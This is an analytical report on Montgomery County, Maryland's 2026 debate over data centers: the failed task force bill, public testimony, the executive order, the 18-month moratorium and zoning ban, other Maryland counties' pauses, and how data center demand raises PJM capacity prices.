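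County law requires an economic and a climate assessment of a bill like this one, but the council learned little from either. The Office of Legislative Oversight's *Economic Impact Statement* (2026) predicted an "insignificant" direct effect, because a task force only gives advice. Any larger effect would depend on what the members recommended and whether the council adopted it, which the analysts could not predict. They gave essentially the same reason for not estimating the effect on emissions. They probably had little choice, since the task force might have recommended anything from welcoming the industry to banning it.

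### The county executive's eight recommendations

Marc Elrich, the county executive, had his own ideas. On 21 January, Montgomery County (2026) announced that he would hold a public forum on 3 February, and he released a draft for people to discuss there. The draft, the Montgomery County Executive's *Data Centers in Montgomery County*, drew heavily on the work of the Frederick and Prince George's task forces. Elrich recommended that the county:

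- create an overlay zone with clean-energy rules, including as much on-site solar as possible, limits on diesel generators and long-duration energy storage;
- make every data center a conditional use;
- require an operations plan covering energy, water, discharge temperatures and stormwater;
- amend the noise ordinance to account for generators;
- increase setbacks and screening near homes;
- make data centers "Bring Your Own Generation", meaning that they would supply all or most of their annual electricity demand from on-site or contracted sources;
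- adopt green design standards;
- tighten limits outside industrial zones and in environmentally sensitive areas.

Much of this overlaps with ZTA 26-01, and MyMCMedia's *Council introduces competing proposals to regulate data centers* reports that Elrich's staff had worked on the amendment's details. For setbacks, Elrich cited Frederick's suggestion of 100 feet or twice the building's height and Prince George's suggestion of 400 feet, but did not choose a number. The sponsors had proposed an additional 500 feet.

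Elrich went much further than they did on energy. Under the generation rule, a data center would have to supply 80 to 100 percent of its annual demand. But a company can match its demand over a year and still draw heavily on the grid on a windless winter night, so the rule would improve grid reliability less than the percentage suggests. It would also permit some fossil fuel, since he asked developers only to "maximize" clean energy. His first recommendation set a firm minimum for clean energy, 10 percent more than the state requires of electricity suppliers.

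People at the forum complained that the draft did not limit water use, and they asked for a moratorium, which it also lacked.

### The forum and the request for a six-month pause

Between 100 and 150 people attended in Rockville on 3 February, and another 187 joined online, according to the staff memo *Summary* (Kogel-Smucker and Hartman-Espada, 2026). Five council members came, including Glass and all three sponsors of the zoning amendment. Speakers mentioned utility costs most often. They also doubted the promised jobs, objected to nondisclosure agreements and asked what would happen to obsolete equipment. Some feared that the companies renting the computers would use them to surveil immigrants.

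WTOP's *Data centers declared 'a terrible idea' at Montgomery County forum* (2026) reports that supporters also spoke. Carl Rios, a small-business owner, saw an opportunity to work with data centers on the county's existing energy problems. Mikey Stotz said that people had also opposed cell towers, breweries and farm stays, which had come anyway. Others argued that the county already allowed data centers on industrial land and that changing the rules would undermine trust in its zoning.

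The Climate Coalition Montgomery County, an alliance of local environmental groups, had asked for a moratorium before the forum. In their 30 January comments on Elrich's draft, Taylor and Walton (2026) asked him to impose one immediately by executive order. The day after the forum, Elrich told reporters that he was inclined to support a moratorium but could not impose one without the council. He thought it could also help developers, since they would know the rules before the county acted on their applications.

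The coalition disagreed with Elrich about his powers. On 13 February, Taylor and Walton (2026), in *Executive Order for a 6-month temporary hold on data centers*, asked for a six-month stop to the acceptance, review and approval of all data center applications. They pointed out that the executives of Frederick and Prince George's counties had issued such orders. Elrich issued one in June, according to Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Unanimously Passes 18-Month Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026). In February he had not yet acted, and people who wanted a pause took their request to the council.

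### Who testified

The hearing on 24 February drew roughly 30 residents, by FOX 5's estimate. The Montgomery County Council's *Public Testimony* (2026) lists 217 written submissions on the zoning amendment, and the council's companion page on Bill 4-26 lists 21 on the task force.

These totals do not measure opinion among the county's million or so residents. An online letter campaign, *MoCo Needs a Data Center Moratorium While Regulations are Crafted*, asked people to write to the council by 5 March and then showed them how to add their testimony to the hearing record. Some of the resulting submissions repeat each other. Kitzmiller (2026), in *Testimony on ZTA 26-01 Data Center Commercial Uses*, and Hodges (2026) both wrote that if data centers were right for the county now, they would still be right in 6 to 12 months. Krause (2026) and Kupelian (2026), in letters dated 26 February, used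 the same sentence about a forum "the other night", though it had been held 23 days earlier.

People who borrowed a paragraph may still believe what it says, and some added their own reasons. Kupelian wrote that she had spoken with Virginians who lived with data centers, and Hodges that her family had moved to the area almost 40 years ago. But a campaign for one position will fill a hearing record with that position regardless of what other residents think, so the submissions are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of county opinion.

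### Study first, zoning later

Karl Held, testifying for the Climate Coalition, asked the council to speed up Bill 4-26, add a moratorium to it, and finish the zoning amendment only after both the task force and the state had issued their reports (*ZTA 26-01 Testimony for February 24 Council Hearing*, 2026). The local Sierra Club wanted the same sequence. It compared data centers to cars and plastics, which brought benefits but were regulated too late to prevent lasting harm.

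RG Steinman (2026), in *Testimony on Bill 4-26, Buildings*, said that passing the amendment first would put "the cart before the horse". She wanted a moratorium on medium and large data centers, but not on the small ones that serve research or local networks. Sue Present (2026), in *Written Testimony*, opposed the amendment outright. She wanted data centers limited to heavy industrial land, with at least 1,000 feet of added setback, approvals that expired after three years, and a bond to pay for removing the buildings if the owner went broke.

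Waiting for better information makes sense only if the county approves no data centers in the meantime. Postponing the amendment without a moratorium would have left the old, looser rule in force and prolonged the situation these witnesses feared. Held and the Sierra Club asked for a moratorium along with the delay, evidently for this reason.

Some of the evidence for delay was weaker than the argument for it. Held told the council that the Dickerson campus would use more than a gigawatt of electricity, a figure he attributed to the developer's chief executive. In March, Bisnow reported a figure less than a third as large. Held also quoted the "Major Negative Effect" on emissions in the Montgomery County Planning Board's climate assessment (2026), but left out the board's view that the amendment would not lead to many new data centers.

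### Zoning and a pause together

Another group, the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, wanted the council to keep working on the zoning amendment but approve no data centers until it had finished. Caroline Taylor (2026), who represented the group in *Testimony ZTA 26-01*, agreed with the sponsors about conditional use and industrial zones but said they had left out the costs that mattered most. She had little interest in the rules on fence colors and trees. She asked for an independent cost-benefit analysis because she thought officials had been relying on the industry's own claims. She said the public would be getting an uncomfortable deal if ratepayers lost $20 for every $10 the county collected in tax.

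Taylor also complained that the Dickerson developer promised the "greenest" water and energy systems but said nondisclosure agreements prevented it from describing them. She proposed requiring applicants to submit an analysis of their cooling and energy systems, along with the noise study the amendment would already require. This was one of the more practical suggestions at the hearing, because it needed no new state powers and a hearing examiner can't judge a promise whose details are secret.

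Doug Siglin of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network told the council that data centers might be inevitable but were "coming at us way too fast", WTOP reported. Frances Stewart, testifying for Elders Climate Action, said its members used data centers every day and did not oppose them (Stewart 2026, *Bill 4-26, Buildings*). She supported the task force and a moratorium, and warned that the state study might miss its September deadline because the governor's veto had delayed the start.

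These witnesses all used the word "moratorium" but meant pauses of very different lengths. The coalition asked for six months in its letter to Elrich, and the form letter suggested six to twelve. A moratorium lasting until the task force reported could have run well into 2027. Present wanted one to continue until the council had considered every law the task force recommended and the new rules had taken effect, which could have taken years. A council member willing to pause for six months would have had good reason to refuse the longer versions.

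### The industrial limit at once

The zoning amendment's supporters agreed on almost nothing else. The Montgomery County Chamber of Commerce backed it as a way to stay competitive for data centers, which it said bring in stable tax revenue and need far fewer public services than most other development. It warned that "any roadblocks" would discourage investment, even though the amendment would keep large data centers out of nearly the whole county. The Chamber was probably comparing the amendment with a moratorium, which it opposed in June in testimony by Franco (2026), *Expedited Bill 24-26, Buildings*.

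Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council argued that developers value a known approval process, even one with strict standards, because their projects need years of lead time and a great deal of capital. She conceded that data centers employ few permanent staff and gave more weight to jobs in construction and skilled trades.

Greater Greater Washington, a nonprofit that campaigns on housing and transport, supported the same amendment to keep land for other uses. Mark Clements (2026) argued that Montgomery had too little buildable land to put data centers where housing or shops could go. He called even the county's largest existing data center, on 10 acres, "practically Lilliputian" compared with a national average of 224 acres. That average is probably for new campuses, since it is about a hundred times the floor area that the county's planners gave for a typical data center. It still supports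 his point that the next proposals would be unlike the buildings the county had already accepted in mixed-use areas.

In *Testimony on ZTA 26-01*, Bob Cissel (2026) endorsed the amendment "as written" on behalf of Montgomery Agricultural Producers. He asked the council to look further at energy prices and to protect the Agricultural Reserve, the farmland in the north and west of the county, from commercial development. Individual farmers and farm workers were more hostile to data centers. Anne Shroeder (2026), who has lived in the reserve for 24 years and runs a farm in Boyds, feared that her bills would rise from the latest, which was already $753. Sophia Brown (2026), who works on a farm near the Dickerson site, wrote that neighbors' wells were running dry. The Dickerson approval already barred the use of groundwater for cooling, which addresses part of Brown's concern, but it did nothing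 about electricity prices.

A farm group can, without contradiction, want data centers confined to industrial land while its members object to one on the industrial land nearest them. Similarly, resident Olivia Burlingame told the council that she saw no real need for new data centers, WTOP reported, but she supported the amendment as a way to limit the harm if the county allowed them.

The environmental group Nature Forward, unlike the Climate Coalition, asked for immediate action. Its *Testimony for ZTA 26-01 Commercial Uses* (2026) proposed counting only facilities with a demand above 20 MW as data centers, clarifying where the 500-foot setback started, and banning all diesel generators in favor of batteries and other carbon-free backup. The sponsors' later draft used the same 20 MW threshold.

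### The developer's case against a moratorium

Scott Wallace, the lawyer for Atmosphere Data Centers, also supported the amendment. He made three requests. The two small ones were to let Atmosphere use metal fencing where the public couldn't see it from a road and keep some lights on all night for safety.

The third, on streams and wetlands, would have changed much more. In a follow-up letter of 5 March, Wallace and Cirner proposed replacing the sponsors' "practicable" test with compliance with existing county, state and federal law. They had a point, as did the planning staff, that the wording was vague, but developers must obey existing law anyway, so their version would have added no protection.

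Wallace mainly warned the council that a moratorium would "significantly delay and quite possibly derail the project". He argued that a moratorium was unnecessary because the site's location and the project's design already limited the effects on neighbors. He also called it unfair because the owner had won its first approval in 2024 and Atmosphere had been following the county's rules since.

The warning about delay is believable. Atmosphere did not yet own the land, and a moratorium that stopped staff from reviewing its application would have delayed the project by roughly the length of the pause. Wallace did not describe the project's contracts and financing, which would have determined whether it could survive the delay.

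Fairness is harder to judge. Atmosphere had spent money relying on an approval that the county gave after a public hearing, and other developers become wary when a council changes its mind midway. On the other hand, Maryland's vested-rights rule gave Atmosphere little protection before it broke ground, and the developer still needed design approval. Only two witnesses had testified at the 2024 hearing, so most people who testified in 2026 were taking part for the first time.

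### The dispute over the 15 seats

Many supporters of a task force disliked the one Glass had proposed. In *Bill 4-26 Buildings*, Karen Metchis (2026) said on behalf of the Sierra Club and the Climate Coalition that the task force's membership "leans heavily on industry". She counted five county officials, six utility and industry representatives and only four members of the public without ties to the industry.

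The bill had no category with six industry seats. Metchis most likely reached that number by combining the two industry experts with the two utility seats and the two for labor and trade, and by counting the economic development corporation as a fifth official. Other groupings give quite different results:

| Grouping | Officials | Industry | Counted separately | Environmental and civic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
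| Metchis's count | 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Economic development corporation moved to industry | 4 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Labor and trade counted separately | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Labor, trade and utilities all counted separately | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each version is defensible. The economic development corporation exists to attract employers, so its representative might well have sided with the industry more often than a fire official would. Building unions want construction work, and at Woodlawn a union leader argued for the data center. But the bill's phrase "labor and trade industry" could cover a union, a contractors' association or both. A power company may gain from a large new customer, but it also has to keep supplying everyone else. The water seat would probably have gone to WSSC Water, a public agency with no shareholders. At the hearing, Taylor cited its warnings about future supply.

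The four environmental and civic seats are the same in every version, so Metchis was right that the public had a small share. Her description of the industry as dominant is less well supported, because even the widest definition gives it seven seats, one short of a majority. If the members voted on their recommendations, the four county departments would usually have decided a dispute, since they could form a majority of eight with the environmental and civic members. Metchis might have answered that people with technical knowledge can shape a report without outvoting anyone, particularly when the other members are volunteers. This is a good argument for including an independent expert, which she also requested.

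Her proposed list had 12 seats. It included an economist with experience of data centers' costs and benefits, a consumer advocate and someone from a farm group, and it reduced the utility, industry and trade seats from six to four. It left out the fire service, although the report had to cover emergency response. It also omitted the two civic association seats and the person from a community with a data center whom she had asked for in the same testimony. She offered the list as an example, so it may have been unfinished.

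In its racial equity statement on the bill, the council's Office of Legislative Oversight called the likely effect indeterminate because nobody knew who would serve on the task force or whether it would consult the public. A 2024 study of the county's boards and committees had found Latino and Asian residents underrepresented among members who reported their race or ethnicity, though four in ten members had not reported it. The office suggested requiring a membership that reflected the county's racial and economic diversity, at least one member with expertise in racial equity, and public engagement designed to reach people whom such bodies often miss. The second suggestion addressed a gap in the bill, which required the task force to assess racial equity but did not require any member to have expertise in it.

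### The committee vote of 9 March

Members of two committees took up the bill together on Monday, 9 March. According to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County Council data center task force fails committee vote*, Natali Fani-González, Marilyn Balcombe and Laurie-Anne Sayles voted against it, and Glass and Kate Stewart voted for it. The three who voted no were the sponsors of ZTA 26-01.

Fani-González said the council had long planned to wait for the state's study and then write a bill on data centers. "We don't need a task force for that," she said. The timing supports her, since the state report was due in September 2026 and the task force could have taken until at least March 2027. The Office of Legislative Oversight's *RESJ Impact Statement* (2026) on the zoning amendment notes that the council had also asked its own analysts for a report on data centers. But the state wasn't studying where in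 Montgomery a data center should go or whether the county's fire service could handle a battery fire. Fani-González also didn't wait for the state before moving ahead with her own zoning amendment, which is defensible because the amendment dealt mainly with location, while the state was studying energy, water and money.

Balcombe thought that the people who would sit on the task force were "already engaged", and Sayles pointed to the council's hearings and Elrich's forum. The main groups had indeed made themselves heard, but the council's analysts classify hearings and forums as one-way engagement, in which residents have little chance to shape a decision, and task forces as two-way. Taylor could complain at a hearing that the developer was withholding information about its cooling system, but on a task force she or someone like her could have spent months questioning industry members about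 how such systems work.

Glass replied that the county might miss its climate goals without this kind of detailed assessment. Montgomery aims to cut emissions by 80 percent by 2027 and 100 percent by 2035. His report would have come too late to help much with the first goal, but it could have helped with the second, because a data center approved in 2026 would still be using electricity in 2035. He also said that the county had no up-to-date definition of a data center. That was a weaker reason for a task force, since the zoning amendment would provide a definition sooner.

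Stewart supported the bill but acknowledged that it would not get out of committee. Glass called the result a "missed opportunity" to involve residents and win their support. In a statement after the vote, he said the county was making "monumental, generational decisions" without first doing the evaluation its residents deserved.

The campaign group Food & Water Watch responded the same day with a call for an immediate moratorium, in *Data Center Task Force Voted Down at MD, Montgomery County Hearing* (2026). The climate groups had hoped to attach a moratorium to Bill 4-26. With that bill stuck in committee, a moratorium would need either a new bill or an order from Elrich.

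## How Montgomery County came to its own moratorium

After Bill 4-26 failed in March 2026, Montgomery County had two ways left to pause data centers. Marc Elrich, the county executive, could order his staff to stop processing permits, or the council could pass a law. An order needs only his signature, but changing the zoning code takes a law, which requires a public hearing and a majority vote. The county used both within seven weeks.

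### Elrich's order

Elrich had told reporters in February that he could not impose a moratorium without the council, but on 12 June he signed one. Executive Order 109-26 directed the county's Department of Permitting Services to stop accepting, processing or considering permit applications for new data centers for six months. According to The MoCo Show's *Elrich Orders Six-Month Pause on New Data Center Permits*, the order covered every proposed project, including the Dickerson campus, and gave the council time to finish its own legislation.

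The permitting department's director, Rabbiah Sabbakhan, wrote to the Montgomery County Planning Board the same day, on the County Executive's letterhead. The zoning code lets the department decide whether an unlisted use is similar enough to a listed one in impact, nature, function and duration. Sabbakhan concluded that data centers were not similar to any listed use, withdrew all earlier advice on the subject, and told the board that they were "not currently approved uses" in the county.

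This reversed the interpretation that the Dickerson proposal depended on. The hearing examiner had accepted in 2024 that a data center was a cable communications system, and Atmosphere DC had filed its new application on that basis in May.

The letter was probably a bigger problem for Atmosphere than the order. The company still needed the hearing examiner to approve its design before it could build, and Elrich said his order would not affect the Montgomery County Planning Board's work on the project, according to WTOP News' *Montgomery County rolls out six-month moratorium on data center permits* (2026). Nature Forward later listed the hearing for 12 and 13 November. The order was due to expire on 12 December, so the order alone might not have delayed the company much. But if a data center no longer counted as a cable communications system, the examiner might have had no category under which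 to approve one.

The letter is also hard to reconcile with a temporary pause. If data centers fit no listed use, they were already prohibited and would remain so after six months. But Sabbakhan said the department would refuse applications while the order was in effect.

### The developer's appeal

Atmosphere appealed in July, arguing that Elrich had overstepped his authority, according to The Banner. Nature Forward quotes the filing as also arguing that the county had "impermissibly" changed its position on what a cable communications system is. Nature Forward describes the appeal as a court case, but The Banner reports that Atmosphere filed it with the county's Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings, which had approved data centers at Dickerson in 2024.

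The argument about authority has some merit. Under the county charter, the council makes the law and the executive carries it out. An executive who tells staff to refuse applications that the code allows people to file comes close to making law himself. Elrich's remark in February suggests that he once thought so too. But he supervises the permitting department, and the executives of Frederick and Prince George's counties had issued similar orders.

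An agency can correct a mistaken reading of its code, but the wording had not changed since 2024, and Atmosphere had spent money relying on the earlier reading. When Elrich confirmed the appeal, he said the county had never had to deal with "these mega data centers" and that its code did not address the issues they raised. That is a good reason to amend the code, but a weaker one for reinterpreting the existing wording.

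Neither the hearings office nor the company appears to have announced a ruling by 5 December 2026. The laws the council passed in July have probably made the appeal moot, since overturning the order would leave them in force.

### From two bills to 18 months

The council was already considering two moratorium bills when Elrich signed his order. Evan Glass's Bill 19-26 would have paused permits for six months, and Will Jawando's Bill 24-26 for two years. Both men were running for county executive. Jawando had Elrich's endorsement, according to Montgomery Community Media, a local broadcaster, and he won the primary that June.

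The council heard from the public on both bills on 16 June. Gannon (2026), speaking for the Montgomery County Civic Federation, an umbrella group of civic associations, supported the two-year version. She said neighborhoods kept having to evaluate major proposals that were already well advanced. The Greater Capital Area Association of REALTORS (2026), which has 11,000 members, opposed both bills.

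The Dickerson proposal partly supports Gannon's complaint, since only two witnesses testified before its 2024 approval. But some neighbors had known about it for a while. Barnes (2026) reports in *'Another piece of the puzzle'* that Steven Findlay, a board member of the Sugarloaf Citizens Association, said the site's owner had contacted the group about four years earlier.

The three sponsors of ZTA 26-01, Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, had voted down the task force in March and had been working on standards for data centers since. On 15 July, in *Data Center Legislation* (2026), they told their colleagues that the county would benefit from "additional space and time". They now wanted the council to put a moratorium into law, and they had told staff to rewrite their zoning amendment as a prohibition. Montgomery Countryside Alliance's *18 Month Moratorium + Companion Prohibition ZTA Passes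 at MoCo Council* (2026) credits the change to its supporters' calls, emails and testimony. The sponsors also cited public input, but they didn't say which part of it had persuaded them.

A week later the council's Economic Development Committee settled on 18 months as a compromise. The council passed the 18-month moratorium, Bill 19-26, on 28 July by 11 votes to none. It runs until early 2028, according to Montgomery Community Media's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*.

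An eighteen-month pause also gives the newly elected council all of 2027 to write rules. A six-month pause would have ended in late January 2027, less than two months after that council took office. Jawando's two-year version would have allowed another six months, but it would have run further past one year, the point at which *Tahoe-Sierra* suggests courts should examine a moratorium more closely.

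### Whether a developer can challenge the law

"They can't appeal it," Council President Natali Fani-González told The Banner after the vote. "It's done." She was right in the narrow sense that Atmosphere couldn't appeal the law to the zoning hearings office. That office could hear an appeal of Elrich's order because the order was a decision by county officials about how to handle permits, but it can't strike down a law.

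However, a court can strike down a moratorium. A developer could sue, arguing that the moratorium takes its property without payment, or that the council singled out one project or failed to follow the required procedure. Some developers claim they acquired the right to build before the pause began. In Georgia, Shadowbox Studios' *Letter of Intent to Zoning Board of Appeals* (2026) contests DeKalb County's refusal to let the company switch a 155-acre project from a film studio to a data center. Atmosphere would have a harder time making that argument in Dickerson under Maryland's vested-rights rule, because it has neither obtained a building permit nor broken ground there.

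The law is still much safer from challenge than the order was. Atmosphere mainly argued that Elrich had done the council's job, but the council itself passed the law. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that Maryland counties have home-rule authority under state law. Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, under which localities have only the powers the state gives them, so a Virginia county has more reason to doubt that it can impose a moratorium at all.

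The June hearing also helps, because it gave opponents a chance to object and left a record of the council's reasons. Judges usually uphold this kind of law if the council could reasonably have thought it would serve the public. They are less likely to defer to an official who may have exceeded his powers.

The zoning amendment that the council adopted the same day may be more open to a legal challenge. At the February hearing, the public commented on a text that allowed data centers on industrial land. The sponsors announced the prohibition on 15 July, a committee approved it on 22 July, and the full council passed it six days later. A challenger could argue that such a large change required a new hearing. The council could answer that the change was hardly a surprise, since many of the speakers in February had asked it to stop approving data centers.

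### What the 25 MW threshold leaves out

The new law defines a data center as a building or group of buildings with an "aggregate monthly electricity demand of at least 25 megawatts", whether current or projected. That is roughly the demand of 20,000 homes. The Dickerson campus, at 300 to 360 MW, is at least 12 times the threshold.

The rule covers groups of buildings, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing a large campus into several 20 MW halls. It also counts projected demand, so a campus is covered from the start even if its first building is small. But the county will depend partly on the developer for that projection, and a company could propose 24 MW and ask to expand later.

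The word "monthly" is less clear. The county could mean the highest demand in a month or the average. A data center that peaks at 30 MW and averages 20 MW would be covered only on the first reading. Utilities often charge large customers according to their monthly peak, which makes the first reading more likely.

The moratorium does not cover anything smaller, as Food & Water Watch acknowledged when it celebrated the vote. This leaves out server rooms in offices and laboratories, which the county's planners had wanted to exempt, but also some substantial data centers. A 24 MW data center would use nearly five times as much electricity as the old Social Security data center in Woodlawn.

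Existing data centers can stay open. Councilmember Dawn Luedtke said before the vote that the county was "not going to do things that shut existing data centers down". All four that the planners identified are probably below the 25 MW threshold, though one that expanded past it would presumably need a permit the county can't currently issue.

### What became of ZTA 26-01

On 28 July the council adopted a heavily amended version of ZTA 26-01, the zoning text amendment that Fani-González, Marilyn Balcombe and Laurie-Anne Sayles had introduced in January, although Montgomery Community Media names Andrew Friedson as its sponsor. It is now Ordinance 20-35 and took effect on 17 August, according to Nature Forward.

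The original January text would have allowed data centers of any size in industrial zones, subject to a hearing and a set of standards. The ordinance instead makes large data centers a separate use and prohibits that use in every zone. Naming the use also makes it hard for a developer to apply under another label, as Atmosphere had done with cable communications systems.

The sponsors, Balcombe, Fani-Gonzalez and Sayles, first tried a compromise. Their draft of *ZTA 26-01* set the threshold at more than 20 MW and applied the extra 500-foot setback to land beside schools and public parks as well as homes. It would also have required developers to submit engineers' plans for backup power and water use. The sponsors still assumed then that the county would approve some large data centers, and the prohibition let the council postpone deciding which ones.

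For smaller data centers, the ordinance may be looser than the January proposal. The proposal would have kept a 20 MW data center out of the mixed-use areas where the county's existing ones stand, but the ordinance doesn't cover a building of that size. Its developer might again have to apply for it as a cable communications system, or the county might treat it as an unlisted use, as Sabbakhan's letter suggests. A future amendment will need to settle this, because data centers smaller than the ones that alarmed residents can still bother neighbors.

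The county's three measures overlap:

| Measure | Began | What it stops | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 109-26 | 12 June 2026 | Permit applications for new data centers | Due to expire on 12 December 2026, but the council's moratorium replaced it |
| Bill 19-26 | When Elrich signed it, after 28 July 2026 | Permits for data centers of 25 MW or more | Early 2028 |
| Ordinance 20-35 | 17 August 2026 | Data centers of 25 MW or more, in every zone | No end date |

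The sponsors described the ordinance as a "bridge" to a full set of rules, but it stays in force until the council changes it. If the council does nothing, large data centers will still be illegal after the moratorium ends in early 2028. Baltimore County extended its own moratorium in September, but without further action it would return to a law that allows large data centers by right.

The debate over whether the moratorium should last six months or two years therefore mattered less than it seemed at the time. With the ordinance in place, the moratorium mainly covers the weeks before 17 August and serves as a backup if a court overturns the ordinance. If council members agree on new rules by mid-2027, they will have to end the moratorium early or wait until 2028 to let anyone use them.

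### Dickerson on hold

The proposal at Dickerson can't go ahead under either law. Barnes reported at the end of September that it was on hold, and Nature Forward wrote that it was difficult to see a path forward. The 2024 approval doesn't allow it to proceed, because Byrne granted that approval to the landowner, Terra Energy, and required detailed plans and a further approval for each phase. So Atmosphere never had an approved final design that it could claim a right to build.

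Chuck McBride, Atmosphere's chief executive, said he was "disappointed" by the vote and called Dickerson a "unique redevelopment opportunity". In the company's May application, its lawyers argued that the five data centers would look like warehouses and that water cooling would make them quieter than air-cooled ones. They said the buildings would not be visible from the canal towpath, and the owner would protect forest on the surrounding agricultural land with a conservation easement. About 250 people would work there.

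The company also argues in its application that the campus would do much less harm than the coal plant that preceded it. That is very likely true of air pollution, but the plant closed in 2020, so neighbors will compare the campus with the quiet site they have now, and the county can compare it with other uses for the land. The company's best argument is that the campus would reuse existing transmission lines on a large industrial tract far from most homes, which hardly any other site in the county offers. Dickerson is the obvious candidate if the council ever allows a hyperscale data center.

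On 17 July, as the vote approached, executives of Atmosphere and Terra Energy wrote to the council that the project would spend more than $70 million on its own substation and that the future user would pay for all the electricity the campus consumed. Those commitments don't address whether such a large new customer would raise the price of power for everyone else on the regional grid.

The council does not seem to have revisited the subject since the election of 3 November. None of the ten most recent bills in Montgomery County Council's *Council Legislation*, enacted between 20 October and 1 December, concerns data centers, though the council lists zoning amendments separately. The new council takes office on 7 December. Term limits barred Elrich from running for executive again, and he ran for a council seat.

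### The state's rating and the other counties

In September 2026, Governor Wes Moore issued an executive order creating a state Data Center Task Force to review projects with an expected peak demand of 25 MW or more. That threshold is nearly the same as Montgomery's but more clearly worded. The task force will measure each project against five state priorities and rate it aligned, conditionally aligned or not aligned, Barnes reports. The priorities include making data centers pay their own way, sharing the economic benefits with Marylanders, and giving communities a voice.

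The rating can't override a county's zoning. Local leaders told Barnes that the state's framework would inform their decisions but not replace them, and they are legally correct. A governor's order directs state agencies, while counties get their power over land use from statutes that only the legislature can change. If the task force rated the Dickerson proposal "aligned", the campus would still be illegal in every zone in the county. Likewise, a poor rating would not by itself stop a county from approving a project that its zoning allowed.

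A good rating would probably help a developer most as an argument to a county council. It might also carry some weight with state agencies. Atmosphere, for example, needs a permit from the Maryland Department of the Environment to take water from the Potomac, but the department has to decide that application under the state's water laws, which a rating does not change.

Some environmental groups called Moore's order too vague and asked the legislature for a statewide pause. New York had gone further in July, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered what S&P Global described as the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. When Maryland's legislature returns in January 2027, it could impose its own pause, or it could limit the counties' power to refuse data centers, as it already has with power plants.

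In the meantime, Maryland's counties have made their own choices:

- **Harford County** adopted a permanent ban in the same week as Elrich's order, according to Food & Water Watch's *Montgomery County, MD Executive Enacts Six-Month Data Center Pause* (2026). It was still the only county in the state with one in September. Bansil (2026), in *How 2 political outsiders led the push*, credits a campaign by two residents, one of whom owns 17 acres beside a golf course where the owner had proposed a hyperscale campus.
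- **Frederick County** stopped accepting and processing applications for new data centers and substations through 31 December. County Executive Jessica Fitzwater ordered this after the Maryland Supreme Court kept a referendum on the county's data center zone off the ballot, as Gibson (2026), in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*, reports. She also required developers to register their projected energy use with the Public Service Commission before going through county review.
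- **Prince George's County** passed its two-year moratorium in July. Like Montgomery's, it applies only to hyperscale data centers, according to WTOP News' *Prince George’s Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development* (2026).
- **Anne Arundel County**, south of Baltimore, chose a 15-month moratorium over an outright ban on 21 September. Gellman (2026), in *Anne Arundel County opts for 15-month data center moratorium over outright ban*, notes that existing data centers there can still expand.
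- **Howard County** considered a temporary halt to development approvals together with a task force, in Howard County Council's *S.M.A.R.T. (Strategic Moratorium for Assessing Responsible Technology) Siting Act* (2026). This was the combination that Montgomery's climate groups had wanted from Bill 4-26.

Developers turned away by one of these counties now have few places to go nearby in Maryland, and each new pause makes the next county more likely to receive their proposals. That gives a county a reason to adopt a pause even if nobody has yet applied to build there. Barnes cites a Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, so the opposition that filled Montgomery's hearing record probably did not come only from an organized letter campaign.

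## Electricity, water, noise and tax revenue: the claims tested

Both councils heard that data centers raise electricity bills, use enormous amounts of water, and disturb and pollute their surroundings. They also heard that data centers bring tax revenue and jobs. HB 270, which the legislature passed over Governor Moore's veto, required a study that was supposed to supply neutral evidence. Legislative staff were due to deliver the report on 1 September 2026 but do not appear to have published it as of 5 December.

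The study therefore has no public findings, and little of its method is public. Baker (2025), in *Senate Bill 116*, told senators that the Department of the Environment would draw on research from Virginia and hire a consultant for its part of the study. The delay weakens Natali Fani-González's argument that Montgomery County could wait for the state's work and didn't need its own task force.

The available evidence comes from PJM's market monitor, state agencies, tax records and a few permits. Many of the other figures come from groups with a stake in the debate.

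### How Virginia's data centers raise Maryland's bills

PJM, the regional grid operator, pays power plant owners for the electricity they generate and pays them separately for *capacity*, a commitment to be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak, adds a margin for breakdowns and holds an auction in which owners name the price they need. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, then pays every accepted owner the price of the last offer, including those who asked for less. When spare plants are scarce, a small rise in the forecast can sharply raise the price they all receive.

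Utilities pay for their share of the peak and pass the cost on to customers. Across most of the region, the capacity price was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024, $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. The annual capacity cost for a home that accounts for 3 kilowatts of the peak would have risen from about $32 to about $360, even if the home used no more electricity.

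Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates the data centers' share of auction costs by recalculating each auction without their demand. It found that existing and projected data center growth added more than $23.1 billion to auction costs for the three years from June 2025, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs*. The latest auction added an estimated $6.3 billion. The two amounts total about $440 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

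The monitor's estimate shows how much less customers would have paid without the growth in data centers. It doesn't show that a data center's megawatt costs more than anyone else's, because in a shortage, removing any other block of demand of the same size would lower the price by about as much.

Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, gives more weight to other causes. She told The Daily Record (2026) that Maryland imports 60 percent of its power, which raises transmission costs, and cited a study that attributed swings in capacity prices partly to market design and limited supply.

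She has a point, and complaints from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential utility customers, support it. *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* describes how the agency pressed PJM to count certain generating units that an earlier auction had left out. PJM at first called the request "counterproductive" but later agreed to it for future auctions. Leaving out units that were still available made supply look scarcer than it was. Still, a shortage depends on demand as well as supply, and data centers are a large part of the demand.

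The industry also argues that growth in electricity demand can lower prices. Maryland Tech Council's *The Opportunity* cites research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, which found that average inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where demand grew most. This can happen where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed cost of the wires. But the research covered 2019 to 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so it is weak evidence for what would happen in a region that is now short of power plants.

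### Paying for forecasts and power lines

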